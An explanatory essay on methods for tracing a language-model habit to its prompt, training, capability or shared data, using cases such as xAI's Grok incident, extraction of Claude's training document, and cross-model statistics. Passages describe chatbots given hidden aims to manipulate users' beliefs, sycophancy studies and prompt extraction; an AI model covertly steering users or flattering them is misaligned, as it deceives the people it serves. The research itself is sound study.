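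xAI turned off Grok's replies on X about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the eleven instructions and replayed the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. It also stated that no other service using its Grok models was affected. If so, the same models behaved acceptably without the added text, which is good evidence for a deployment cause.

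xAI has an interest in blaming old code instead of its model, and it published no rates from its experiments. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether each of the three lines did harm on its own or whether Grok needed all three. The timing and the unaffected services still make xAI's account fairly convincing. The case also shows how a visible prompt can mislead. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on the day it shut Grok's replies off, so anyone watching from outside could easily have concluded that this line was the cause.

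The incident later affected Grok through web search results, another kind of hidden text. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme calling it "MechaHitler", according to xAI's explanation in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). An investigator who read only the system prompt would have missed these results.

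### Deleting the prompt line by line

xAI's eleven instructions also show how quickly the number of tests can grow. Removing each line in turn takes 11 versions of the prompt. This finds any line that is necessary, but it misses lines that can stand in for each other. Removing every pair takes another 55 versions, and testing every possible combination takes 2¹¹, or 2,048.

It is usually better to start by deleting half of the prompt. The investigator checks whether the behaviour remains, then repeats the process on the half that seems responsible. If one line out of eleven causes the behaviour, this method finds it in at most four rounds. It can fail when two lines cause the behaviour only in combination and end up in different halves. The investigator should therefore also add the suspected lines to a neutral prompt, first individually and then together, to see whether they are enough to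 produce the behaviour.

Chance can also produce false culprits. If none of the eleven lines matters and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the probability of blaming at least one line is

$$1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 0.43$$

if the tests are independent. A line that looks responsible therefore needs a second test on new conversations. It also helps to replace the line with a harmless one of similar length, because almost any edit can change some answers. Zahran and colleagues found this when they changed nothing but the date.

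### Swapping prompts between models

Deleting lines from the prompt shows how it affects one model. To find out whether the model matters too, the investigator tests two models, each with the suspected prompt and a neutral one. Suppose the suspected prompt is the one from Claude's app, and the neutral prompt is about as long but has no guidance on wellbeing. The table shows invented rates of bedtime advice in long chats for the four combinations.

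| What is at work | Claude, neutral prompt | Claude, Claude's app prompt | Rival, neutral prompt | Rival, Claude's app prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt effect only | 2% | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| Model effect only | 40% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Interaction only | 2% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| A mixture | 10% | 40% | 2% | 8% |

If there is only a prompt effect, either model gives the advice when it has the app's prompt. If there is only a model effect, Claude gives the advice whatever its prompt, and the rival rarely does. In an interaction, the effect of the prompt depends on the model. In the "interaction only" row, Claude gives the advice only with the app's prompt, and the same prompt has no effect on the rival. Claude may have a trained tendency that the prompt brings out.

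Most users compare Claude in its own app with a rival in the rival's app, which changes both the model and the prompt. If the rival's prompt is neutral about sleep, these users will see 40% for Claude and 2% for the rival in every row of the table, so their comparison can't distinguish between the four cases.

The size of the interaction is the prompt's effect on Claude minus its effect on the rival:

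$$I = (p_{\text{Claude, app}} - p_{\text{Claude, neutral}}) - (p_{\text{rival, app}} - p_{\text{rival, neutral}})$$

In the mixture, this is (40 − 10) − (8 − 2) = 24 percentage points. Because four uncertain rates go into the result, its standard error is larger than that of a comparison between two:

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n_j}}$$

With 200 conversations in each combination, the standard error is 4.6 points and the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 15 to 33 points. With 30 conversations in each, the interval runs from about 1 to 47 points, so the interaction could be negligible or very large.

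Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. In the mixture, the app's prompt raises Claude's rate by many more percentage points than the rival's, but it multiplies both rates by four. An investigator could correctly report either a large interaction in percentage points or a fourfold increase in the advice from both models, so it is best to publish all four rates.

For a fair comparison, an investigator who gives Claude's system prompt to a rival model should replace Claude's name and remove references to tools that the rival does not have. If the name stays, the rival may imitate what it has read about Claude. Comparing an empty prompt with a long, neutral one shows whether prompt length alone makes a difference.

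xAI's account of the July incident covers only half of such a table, because it compares Grok with and without the added instructions. It reports no test on another company's model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models learn from unfiltered online text and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material. If Hall is right, other models might have responded to the eleven lines in much the same way. Giving those lines and the same threads to ChatGPT or Claude would test this.

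### A text that Claude had learned in training

When a model recites what looks like its prompt, the text may be the real prompt, an invention or something remembered from training. In late November 2025, Richard Weiss asked the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message, and several answers listed a section called "soul_overview", about Claude's character and values. Weiss knew that Claude models often invent parts of their prompts, but *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that when Weiss regenerated the response ten times, the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. Weiss eventually extracted about 14,000 tokens. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* reports that Reddit users also got Claude to produce passages with identical wording.

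Repetition of a long passage is strong evidence that the model did not invent it, because small uncertainties compound with each token. Suppose a model is inventing a 1,000-token passage, and the most likely token at each step has a 99% chance of being chosen. The probability that the model chooses the most likely token every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Ten nearly identical copies therefore suggest that each token was almost certain to be chosen, as it would be if the model were reciting a text it had seen.

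This reasoning only works if the software picks tokens at random. If it always takes the highest-scoring token, an invented passage can also come out the same each time. Regenerating a response also reuses the earlier conversation, so it is better evidence if separate users get the same words from different conversations.

Getting the same text repeatedly doesn't show whether it was in the prompt, since a model copying from its prompt would also produce the same text each time. Weiss argued that the text was "too lossy to be runtime injection", as quoted in WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025). A model with the text in its prompt should copy it almost perfectly, whereas this text was stable but had small errors. Readers later pointed out that the extracted version repeated some segments word for word before continuing, which also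 looks more like faulty memory than copying. A more direct test is to ask for the text through the API with an empty system prompt. If it still appears, the app's prompt cannot be its source.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the extracted text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She described most of the extractions as "pretty faithful" but not always completely accurate. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic published an official version in January 2026. It is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 system prompt.

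Anthropic explains in *Claude new constitution* that it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses that can help train later models. Claude may therefore have learned the document's contents both from the text and from many examples based on it.

Askell confirmed where the text came from, but this does not show that the document caused any particular habit. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended. A model can recite a rule it doesn't follow, or behave as a document describes for other reasons. To show that a passage caused a habit, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without that passage and the examples based on it.

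### Instructions that forbid the habit

An investigator can also instruct the model in the prompt to avoid the behaviour. If Claude still told users to go to bed after being instructed never to mention sleep, it would be hard to attribute that advice to an instruction in the prompt.

The experimenter who posted the Opus 4.5 transcripts tried this with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. In self-play, GPT-5.2 tended to drift into designing systems and procedures. Other models drifted in other directions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) also found that where self-play debates settle depends on the model. The experimenter wrote a prompt with nine prohibitions, covering frameworks, numbered versions, code, decision trees and similar things, and asked for a natural conversation instead.

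The conversation began with a discussion of people who are busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22, GPT-5.2 had produced a branching decision system in which the other speaker chose two words from a list and received a ten-minute task. The conversation ended with a set of rules for writing a rough paragraph. The experimenter also ran three conversations with the same prohibitions and an instruction to talk about climbing. These stayed on climbing, but in the one quoted at length, the two copies analysed a fall as a detailed chain of causes and effects.

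This result favours a trained habit over a prompt effect, because the prompt discouraged the behaviour, but it is not decisive. By mentioning "protocols" and "decision trees", the prohibitions could have made those ideas more likely to come up. A prompt that asked for casual conversation without listing the forbidden things would test this. The instruction may also have lost influence as the conversation grew longer, since each reply added more of GPT-5.2's own writing to the context. Whether a set of writing tips counts as "designing a system" depends on the definition, so someone who doesn't know which prompt produced each transcript should score them.

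A prompt edit can also stop a behaviour without showing that the old prompt caused it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. The Decoder reports that its prompt contained no instruction to do this and asked for sources representing all sides. Willison attributed the searches to Grok having information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, and said it was also working on a fix to the underlying model. The new line could suppress the searches even though no earlier line had asked for them.

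A habit that survives every change of prompt could have come from any part of training. GPT-5.2 might have learned to design systems from technical writing in pre-training, from structured example answers, or from rewards for replies that looked useful. Further prompt tests cannot tell these sources apart, because the habit would persist under a new prompt in each case. Other companies' models may also share the habit. A habit that no longer needs a prompt may still have started with one. ChatGPT's talk of goblins, for instance, goes back to a reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality.

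## Repeating the test on other developers' models

If Claude still gives bedtime advice however the prompt is changed, the next step is to check whether other companies' models give it too. Many people start with this test, typing the same message into two chat apps. The result is hard to interpret even with careful measurement, because chat models resemble each other for many reasons besides ability.

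### Choosing the comparison models

For the bedtime habit, a reasonable set would be two Claude models, two from OpenAI, two from Google, and one open model whose developer publishes its training data, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The investigator should settle the list before running any tests, because otherwise they may be tempted to keep adding models until one gives the answer they hoped for.

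Testing one model per company is not enough, because versions from the same company can differ as much as ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 did in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. Anyone who had tested only one of those two and treated it as typical of OpenAI's models would have been wrong.

The models should also have similar abilities, especially the ones the habit requires. If another developer's model loses track of a chat after twenty messages, the fact that it doesn't mention sleep is little evidence of how it was trained.

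Recording where each model came from, as far as anyone knows, also helps. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*, the software company Cursor built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone testing both would be testing the same base model twice under two company names.

A product's answers may sometimes come from a different model than the one it names. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding about 300,000 customer requests to Claude within ten days and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. If that is true, someone who compared Claude with Kimi during that period may have compared Claude with itself. Running an open model on one's own hardware avoids this problem.

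### What full, partial and failed replication imply

If every model shows the behaviour at a similar rate, one developer's private data probably isn't necessary for it. The behaviour could still come from training practices that developers share, from abilities that capable models share, or from a fault in the test, such as a simulated user whose messages prompt it.

If only the original model shows the behaviour, that is evidence that the behaviour comes from that model's own training, provided that the other models were capable of it and the investigator ran enough conversations.

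Most results fall between the two, and then it matters which models show the behaviour.

| Models that show the behaviour | Leading explanation | What else could produce this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's models only, as with outbursts of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini | That developer's data or rewards | Other developers trained the behaviour out |
| Models with the same base, from different companies | Something they inherited from the base | Similar post-training |
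| The abler models of every developer | Capability | Abler models are often newer, with newer training text |
| All models, at very different rates | A common tendency that each developer's training strengthens or weakens | A judge that misses more cases in some models |
| A scattering with no visible order | Too few conversations | A test prompt that suits some models better than others |

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained a partial replication, the extent of which depends heavily on how the results are counted. They asked models to answer as particular kinds of people, and measured how far one attribute, such as a high tolerance for risk, shifted the choice between two answers. They then compared each model before and after post-training. The simplest possibility was that training multiplies the effect of every attribute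 by the same factor, but each attribute could instead have its own factor, which may also depend on the task.

Zhou and colleagues fitted both versions on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. The version with separate factors predicted better in six of the seven models. The improvement was statistically significant in two, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, and only OLMo-3 passed every further check.

Counting significant results is a poor way to summarise tests on several models. On the study's scale, the improvement was 2.11 points in the Tülu model and 1.28 in Qwen2.5, but only Qwen2.5's was statistically significant, because significance also depends on how noisy each estimate is. To claim that two models differ, an investigator has to test the difference between them, not just show that only one result was significant.

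The seven models also come from only three developers. Three are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, three come from Ai2, and one is Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 made Tülu by post-training the Llama 3.1 base model, but it improved by 2.11 points while Meta's version improved by 0.07, so models with the same base can behave differently.

Whether a behaviour replicates also depends on how broadly the investigator defines it. Zhou and colleagues applied one model's factors to another, adjusting only for overall strength, and in 40 of 42 attempts the predictions were worse than those from a single shared factor. Training may therefore reshape the effects of personas unevenly in several models, but differently in each. Similarly, if one model nagged its users about sleep and another about drinking water, that would replicate "unrequested health advice" but not "bedtime advice".

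### A persuasion experiment with two models

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied whether chatbots with hidden motives can change people's beliefs. They recruited 1,035 people, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100. Four of the six versions of the chatbot's instructions gave it a hidden aim, either harmful or helpful to the user, and the other two were controls without one.

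The team then repeated the experiment with 115 new participants and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ratings moved by an average of 15.8 points with Gemini and 15.7 with GPT-4o. The standardised effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by its spread) were 0.167 for Gemini and 0.148 for GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues conclude that the effect generalises across leading models, but call for tests on more model families.

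The close match in points is weaker evidence than it looks because the averages ignore direction. A person who moves the slider up 15 points and one who moves it down 15 both count as a change of 15. People who are unsure of their opinion would move the slider like this even if the chatbot persuaded nobody. If *d* has its usual meaning for before-and-after ratings, the average net movement was only about 3 points with either model.

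The effect sizes take direction into account, but the Gemini estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 115 people. Under the same reading of *d*, the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.35 for Gemini and from 0.09 to 0.21 for GPT-4o. Gemini's true effect could be twice GPT-4o's, or close to zero. With a sample this small, the two estimates could easily have been further apart.

The comparison also pools all six versions of the instructions, each of which had only about 19 people for Gemini. In the GPT-4o experiment, a harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds that a person moved towards the harmful belief. Comparing the size of that effect in the two models would be more informative about manipulation than comparing the pooled averages.

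Taken at face value, the agreement between the two models makes it less likely that the effect depends on something specific to GPT-4o's training. The instructions could still be the cause, since both models received the same ones and four of the six gave the chatbot a hidden aim. Similar training could also explain the effect, because OpenAI and Google both train their models to be agreeable and articulate, and so could general ability, because both models can hold a fluent conversation. The effect may also come from the participants, if people tend to revise a rating after thinking about the topic with anyone for ten minutes. A control group that discussed the question with a person, or read a neutral article about it, would test this.

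### Shared text and shared mistakes

Six other models giving bedtime advice would count as six independent confirmations only if they had no common source for the habit, and chat models have many common sources.

A behaviour that models from different developers share may come from human writing. Besides their own 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues examined 43 open models from the original *Artificial Hivemind* study, and the river metaphor for time appeared in 90.2% of those 43 models' answers. People have used the metaphor since at least Heraclitus, so only a comparison with human answers could show whether models use it more than people do. They collected answers from people in a small pilot, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

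Other similarities are harder to trace to old human writing. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". *Artificial Hivemind* found average similarities of 71% to 82% between pairs of models. It suggests shared data sources or model-written text in the training data as possible causes, but can't determine the cause because the companies keep their training details private.

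Wrong answers are more revealing than right ones, because two models can agree on a right answer just because it is right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

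Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two students from different schools would fall for the same trick question. But Kim and colleagues found that some pairs of models agree much more than others, which tempting options alone don't explain. In the larger collection, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the analysis accounted for developer and architecture.

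The oddest pair was Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer. On the roughly 3,000 questions that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. That many identical errors can't plausibly be coincidence, so either the models share an undisclosed origin or the data were mixed up. An investigator can easily compare two models' wrong answers in this way before treating the models as separate evidence.

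### Models trained on other models' answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A large and a small model from the same company may therefore share a habit because the small one learned it from the large one.

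Distillation also happens between companies, sometimes openly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the American company's first language model as trained from scratch. But The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* reports that the company used other open models, including Kimi K2.5, to help generate some of the early post-training data. "From scratch" evidently means that the company did not start from another model's parameters, which does not rule out Inkling having learned from another model's answers.

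Other cases are in dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Infobae reports that by the autumn Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and said that Alibaba had turned Claude's reasoning into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese developers and lists GPT, Gemini and Grok among the sources as well as Claude. China has publicly rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but even while the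 claims are unresolved, they are a reason to think that results from Claude and Qwen may not be independent evidence.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a rival model has a 90% chance of giving bedtime advice if the habit is general among capable chat models. If the habit comes from Claude's own training, the chance might be 5% for an unrelated rival and 60% for one that learned from Claude's conversations. Finding the habit in the unrelated rival would then favour the general explanation by 18 to 1, while finding it in the other would favour that explanation by only 1.5 to 1.

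However, distillation does not copy everything. A model learns from the answers its developer collected, and a million solutions to programming problems may contain no bedtime advice. Anthropic expects illicit copies of Claude to mostly lack its safeguards. Judging whether a particular habit could have spread through distillation requires knowing what kinds of conversation the other developer collected, which companies seldom disclose.

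### The effective number of models

The survey correction that applies to turns within a conversation can also give a rough count of independent models. Suppose there are *n* models, the measurement for each has the same variance *σ*², and every pair of models has the same correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

An average of *n*<sub>eff</sub> independent models would have variance *σ*²/*n*<sub>eff</sub>. Setting the two equal gives

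$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Models tested | Effective number at *ρ* = 0.2 | Effective number at *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 1.75 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 |

The last row is 1/*ρ*, the upper limit on the number of independent models that any number of correlated models can be equivalent to. At a correlation of 0.5, testing a hundred models is equivalent to testing fewer than two independent ones.

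Measured correlations are often in this range. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones.

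Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even higher correlation between the errors of leading models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

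Matching models on ability can conflict with choosing independent ones, because the best-matched models may also be the least independent. One solution is to include a few weaker models from unrelated developers. If a small, unrelated model also tells people to go to bed, that is good evidence against a cause specific to Claude. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model may just not be capable enough.

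Nobody knows why leading models share so many errors. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the questions were for the small models, and the correlation between errors barely changed on their main set of questions. They also trained three small models with a common reinforcement learning method, which slightly lowered the correlation between those models' errors. So this kind of training does not seem enough to explain the shared errors, at least in small models.

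The formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, which is only loosely true of language models. Suppose four of seven models are near-copies of each other, and the other three are unrelated to any other model. The average correlation is 0.29 and the formula gives 2.6 independent models, but an investigator who recognised the near-copies would count four. In Kohli's data, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second calculation that does not assume they are equal gave almost the same answer.

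Testing a single habit also gives too little data to estimate *ρ*, because it yields only one rate per model, whereas Kohli had 1,000 questions. Using the value of 0.39 from a reasoning test assumes that models share conversational habits to the same degree as they share reasoning errors, and there is little reason to expect that. A better estimate would come from measuring several dozen unrelated habits in the same models and checking how often each pair has the same ones.

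Correlated answers also don't necessarily mean correlated errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models vote on whether software packages contained cryptography. The variance in the number of "yes" votes per package was about 3.1 times what it would be if the votes were independent. That gives a correlation of 0.52, which makes the five votes equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. But five good models should all vote "yes" on a package that does contain cryptography. Some of the correlation therefore comes from accuracy, and the models' errors may be less correlated than their votes.

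If general ability causes a habit, capable models should share it, so discounting them for being alike would throw away evidence. Only the correlation that comes from copying, shared base models and shared text calls for a discount, and the formula cannot separate it from the rest. The effective number is best used as a warning against counting seven models as seven independent pieces of evidence, because it is too crude to serve as a precise weight in Bayes' rule.

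### When a model lacks the behaviour

Investigators can also make the opposite error, by forgetting that a developer may have suppressed the habit in a model that lacks it.

Zhou and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3 strengthened the effects of personas in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effects of gender in all three kinds of task. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude from its weak response to gender that it had learned little about gender from its training text, even though the base model had responded more strongly. The study does not show whether Ai2 intended to weaken this response.

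The same thing could soon happen with the bedtime habit, which Anthropic hopes to fix in future models. If it succeeds, a later Claude will look just like a rival that never had the habit, even though it may have been trained on much the same text as the Claude that did. Comparing the finished models cannot show whether the habit was removed or never developed. Older versions of the rival may help, because a habit that was common in one version and gone in the next probably did not disappear for lack of ability. Developers' published guidelines may help too, since a company that tells its model not to comment on users' personal lives has probably also trained it not to.

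## Testing for capability, architecture and conversation format

Suppose that models from several unrelated developers also tell their users to go to bed. The models may all be capable enough to detect that a conversation has gone on for hours, or their networks may produce text in the same way. The conversation format may also cause the behaviour, since each reply becomes part of the input for the next. To separate these causes from similar training, an investigator has to vary capability, architecture or conversation format while keeping the training as constant as possible.

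### Size ladders

A size ladder is a set of models from one family and generation that differ mainly in how many parameters they have. If the bedtime habit depends on ability, its rate should change steadily from the smallest model to the largest. Pythia, a set of open base models from the research group EleutherAI, is close to an ideal ladder because every size learned from the same text in the same order. Models in a commercial ladder may differ in more than size, since the small model may have learned from the large one's answers or had different post-training.

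A small model can also get a low score because it doesn't understand the question. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, asked open models about 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Is it true that you are conscious?" In the Qwen family, the average probability of "yes" fell from about 0.47 at 0.6 billion parameters to under 0.2 at 32 billion. In the Llama family, it rose from about 0.08 at 3 billion parameters to roughly a quarter at 8 billion and 70 billion. But the smallest Llama model gave "yes" a probability of only about 0.35 even when the questions were about humans. It probably didn't understand the questions, so its score of 0.08 is poor evidence that it was denying consciousness, and the upward trend in Llama depends entirely on that score.

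Even a clear trend with model size may depend on training. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 206 open models a questionnaire about themselves. One scale measures how readily a model claims states that developers tend to discourage in an assistant, such as distress, loss of control or a wish for power. Size barely correlated with the score among base models (0.11), but larger post-trained models scored lower (−0.42). If size alone lowered the score, it should have done so in the base models too. Larger models may learn this restraint more thoroughly, or developers may put more work into training it. Plisiecki and colleagues call the finding exploratory, so it needs to be replicated on new models.

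In an earlier round with 41 chat models, the lowest-scoring quarter endorsed statements of distress at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering as themselves, but at 0.47 when imitating a person, so they could still produce the words. If a comparison across model sizes included only the finished models' answers about themselves, this ability would seem to shrink as models get larger.

### Comparing families with regression

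To use models from several families at once, an investigator can fit a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = \alpha_f + \beta C_m$$

Here *p*ₘ is the habit's rate in model *m*, and *C*ₘ is the model's general ability score, such as its average on several benchmarks. Each family *f* has its own baseline, *α*<sub>f</sub>. The slope *β* describes how the habit changes with ability within a family. The left side is the log-odds of the habit, which keeps the predicted rates between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, one more point of ability multiplies the odds by about 1.65, which raises a 10% rate to about 15% and a 50% rate to about 62%.

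An invented example shows why the family baselines matter. One company's three models have ability scores of 1, 2 and 3, and all give bedtime advice in 10% of long chats. Another company's models score 4, 5 and 6, and all give it in 40%. Without family baselines, the regression would show the advice increasing with ability. With them, *β* is zero, because the rate is the same at every ability score within each company.

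Family baselines don't remove all confounding, because the more capable models in a family are usually also newer, and a developer may change its training text, raters and behaviour guidelines between versions. If every new Claude were both more capable and trained to show more concern for users, *β* would combine the two effects. Adding the release date to the regression helps only if capability sometimes varies independently of date, as when a company releases a small and a large model on the same day.

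The number of models also limits what a regression can show. Ten thousand chats with six models give six precise rates, but six points are too few to separate the effects of ability, date and family. Models that never or always show the habit are also a problem, because their log-odds are infinite and a rate of 100% cannot rise.

### Thresholds that come from the metric

A habit sometimes seems to appear suddenly at a certain model size even though the underlying ability has grown smoothly. Suppose a model has to write a 20-word answer without a mistake, and it gets each word right with probability *a*, independently of the others. The probability of a perfect answer is then *a*²⁰.

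| Accuracy per word | Perfect 20-word answers |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |

Suppose a 20-word answer counts as correct only if every word is right, and errors are independent. Raising the accuracy per word from 0.8 to 0.9, an increase of an eighth, then makes perfect answers about ten times as common. In a small test, the model with 0.8 accuracy would probably seem unable to do the task at all. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), and found that many apparently sudden abilities grow smoothly under metrics that give partial credit.

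Conversational habits can create the same illusion. Commenting on a late night may require recalling when the chat began, working out how long it has lasted, and judging that this is worth mentioning. A modest improvement at each step can make the remark much more common. It helps to measure the steps separately, for instance by asking each model how long the conversation has lasted. If a habit varies in strength, the investigator can report results at several cut-offs instead of one.

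### The dispute over sycophancy and scale

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user, then asked a question that user would probably have a view on. Larger models more often chose the answer that matched the user's likely view. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and natural language processing research. The trend was present before any reinforcement learning, so sycophancy seemed to come with model size.

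The blogger nostalgebraist found this startling, because a base model has no obvious reason to expect an assistant it has never encountered to flatter users. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023) reports nostalgebraist's results from running Anthropic's test on OpenAI's models. The base models showed little or no sycophancy, and it did not increase with size. Two post-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic.

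In the same year, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google published *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They found that sycophancy in PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters, increased with model size and with training to follow instructions. A little further training on artificial examples, in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion, reduced it.

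Sycophancy rose with model size in Anthropic's and Google's families but changed little with size in OpenAI's base models, so size alone can't be enough to cause it. Some ability is probably necessary, since a model can't tailor its answers to a user's beliefs without working out what they are. The families could differ because of their training text or because of how each model responded to the test's dialogue format. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic never released the base models that Perez and colleagues tested.

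### Reports of experience under self-referential prompts

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, link reports of subjective experience to model size. In their first experiment, they told seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was, and another language model judged whether each answer reported one. One control replaced the first prompt with a similarly worded request for a history of the Roman Empire. Another asked for ideas about consciousness instead, and a third left out the first prompt. Each model answered 50 times in each condition.

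| Model | No first prompt | Ideas about consciousness | Roman history | Self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

In their second experiment, Berg and colleagues steered the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into more interpretable components called features, and picked features that seemed related to deception and role-play. After the self-referential prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious. It answered yes in 96% of trials with these features turned down and in 16% with them turned up. Its truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was 0.44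 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims of consciousness were role-play, turning up the role-play features should have made them more common.

The third experiment asked the models to describe their current state in five adjectives. The answers had an average similarity of 0.657 after the self-referential prompt, 0.628 after the Roman history prompt, and about 0.6 in the other two conditions. Berg and colleagues see this as independently trained models converging on a shared state. But the gap between 0.657 and 0.628 is small. Its tiny *p*-value was calculated as if 9,591 pairs of answers were independent, when they come from only 139 answers. Some of the similarity also comes from the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "focused", "present", "recursive", "self-referential" and "disciplined", and all of these except "recursive"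 echo words in the prompt.

In the last experiment, the models worked on 50 paradoxes, such as planning how to demolish a city without harming a single being, and then reflected on any inner conflict. A judge rated the self-awareness in these reflections from 1 to 5. Ratings were highest after the self-referential prompt.

Berg and colleagues conclude that newer and larger models respond more strongly. In the first experiment, only the two Gemini models provide evidence for this, because the other five were already at 100%. The 30-point gap between the Gemini models is too large to be chance, but Google has not published their sizes, and Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in training as well as ability. The paradox ratings leave more room for differences, and newer and larger models did score higher within each family. But size and generation changed together, so this is weak evidence about the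 effect of size.

The comparison between prompts is also flawed because only the self-referential prompt tells the model to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". The usual denial, that an AI language model has no experiences, is an abstract explanation, so the prompt may work mainly by ruling it out. To check, an investigator could use the same instruction with a task unrelated to the self, such as concentrating on the imagined sound of rain.

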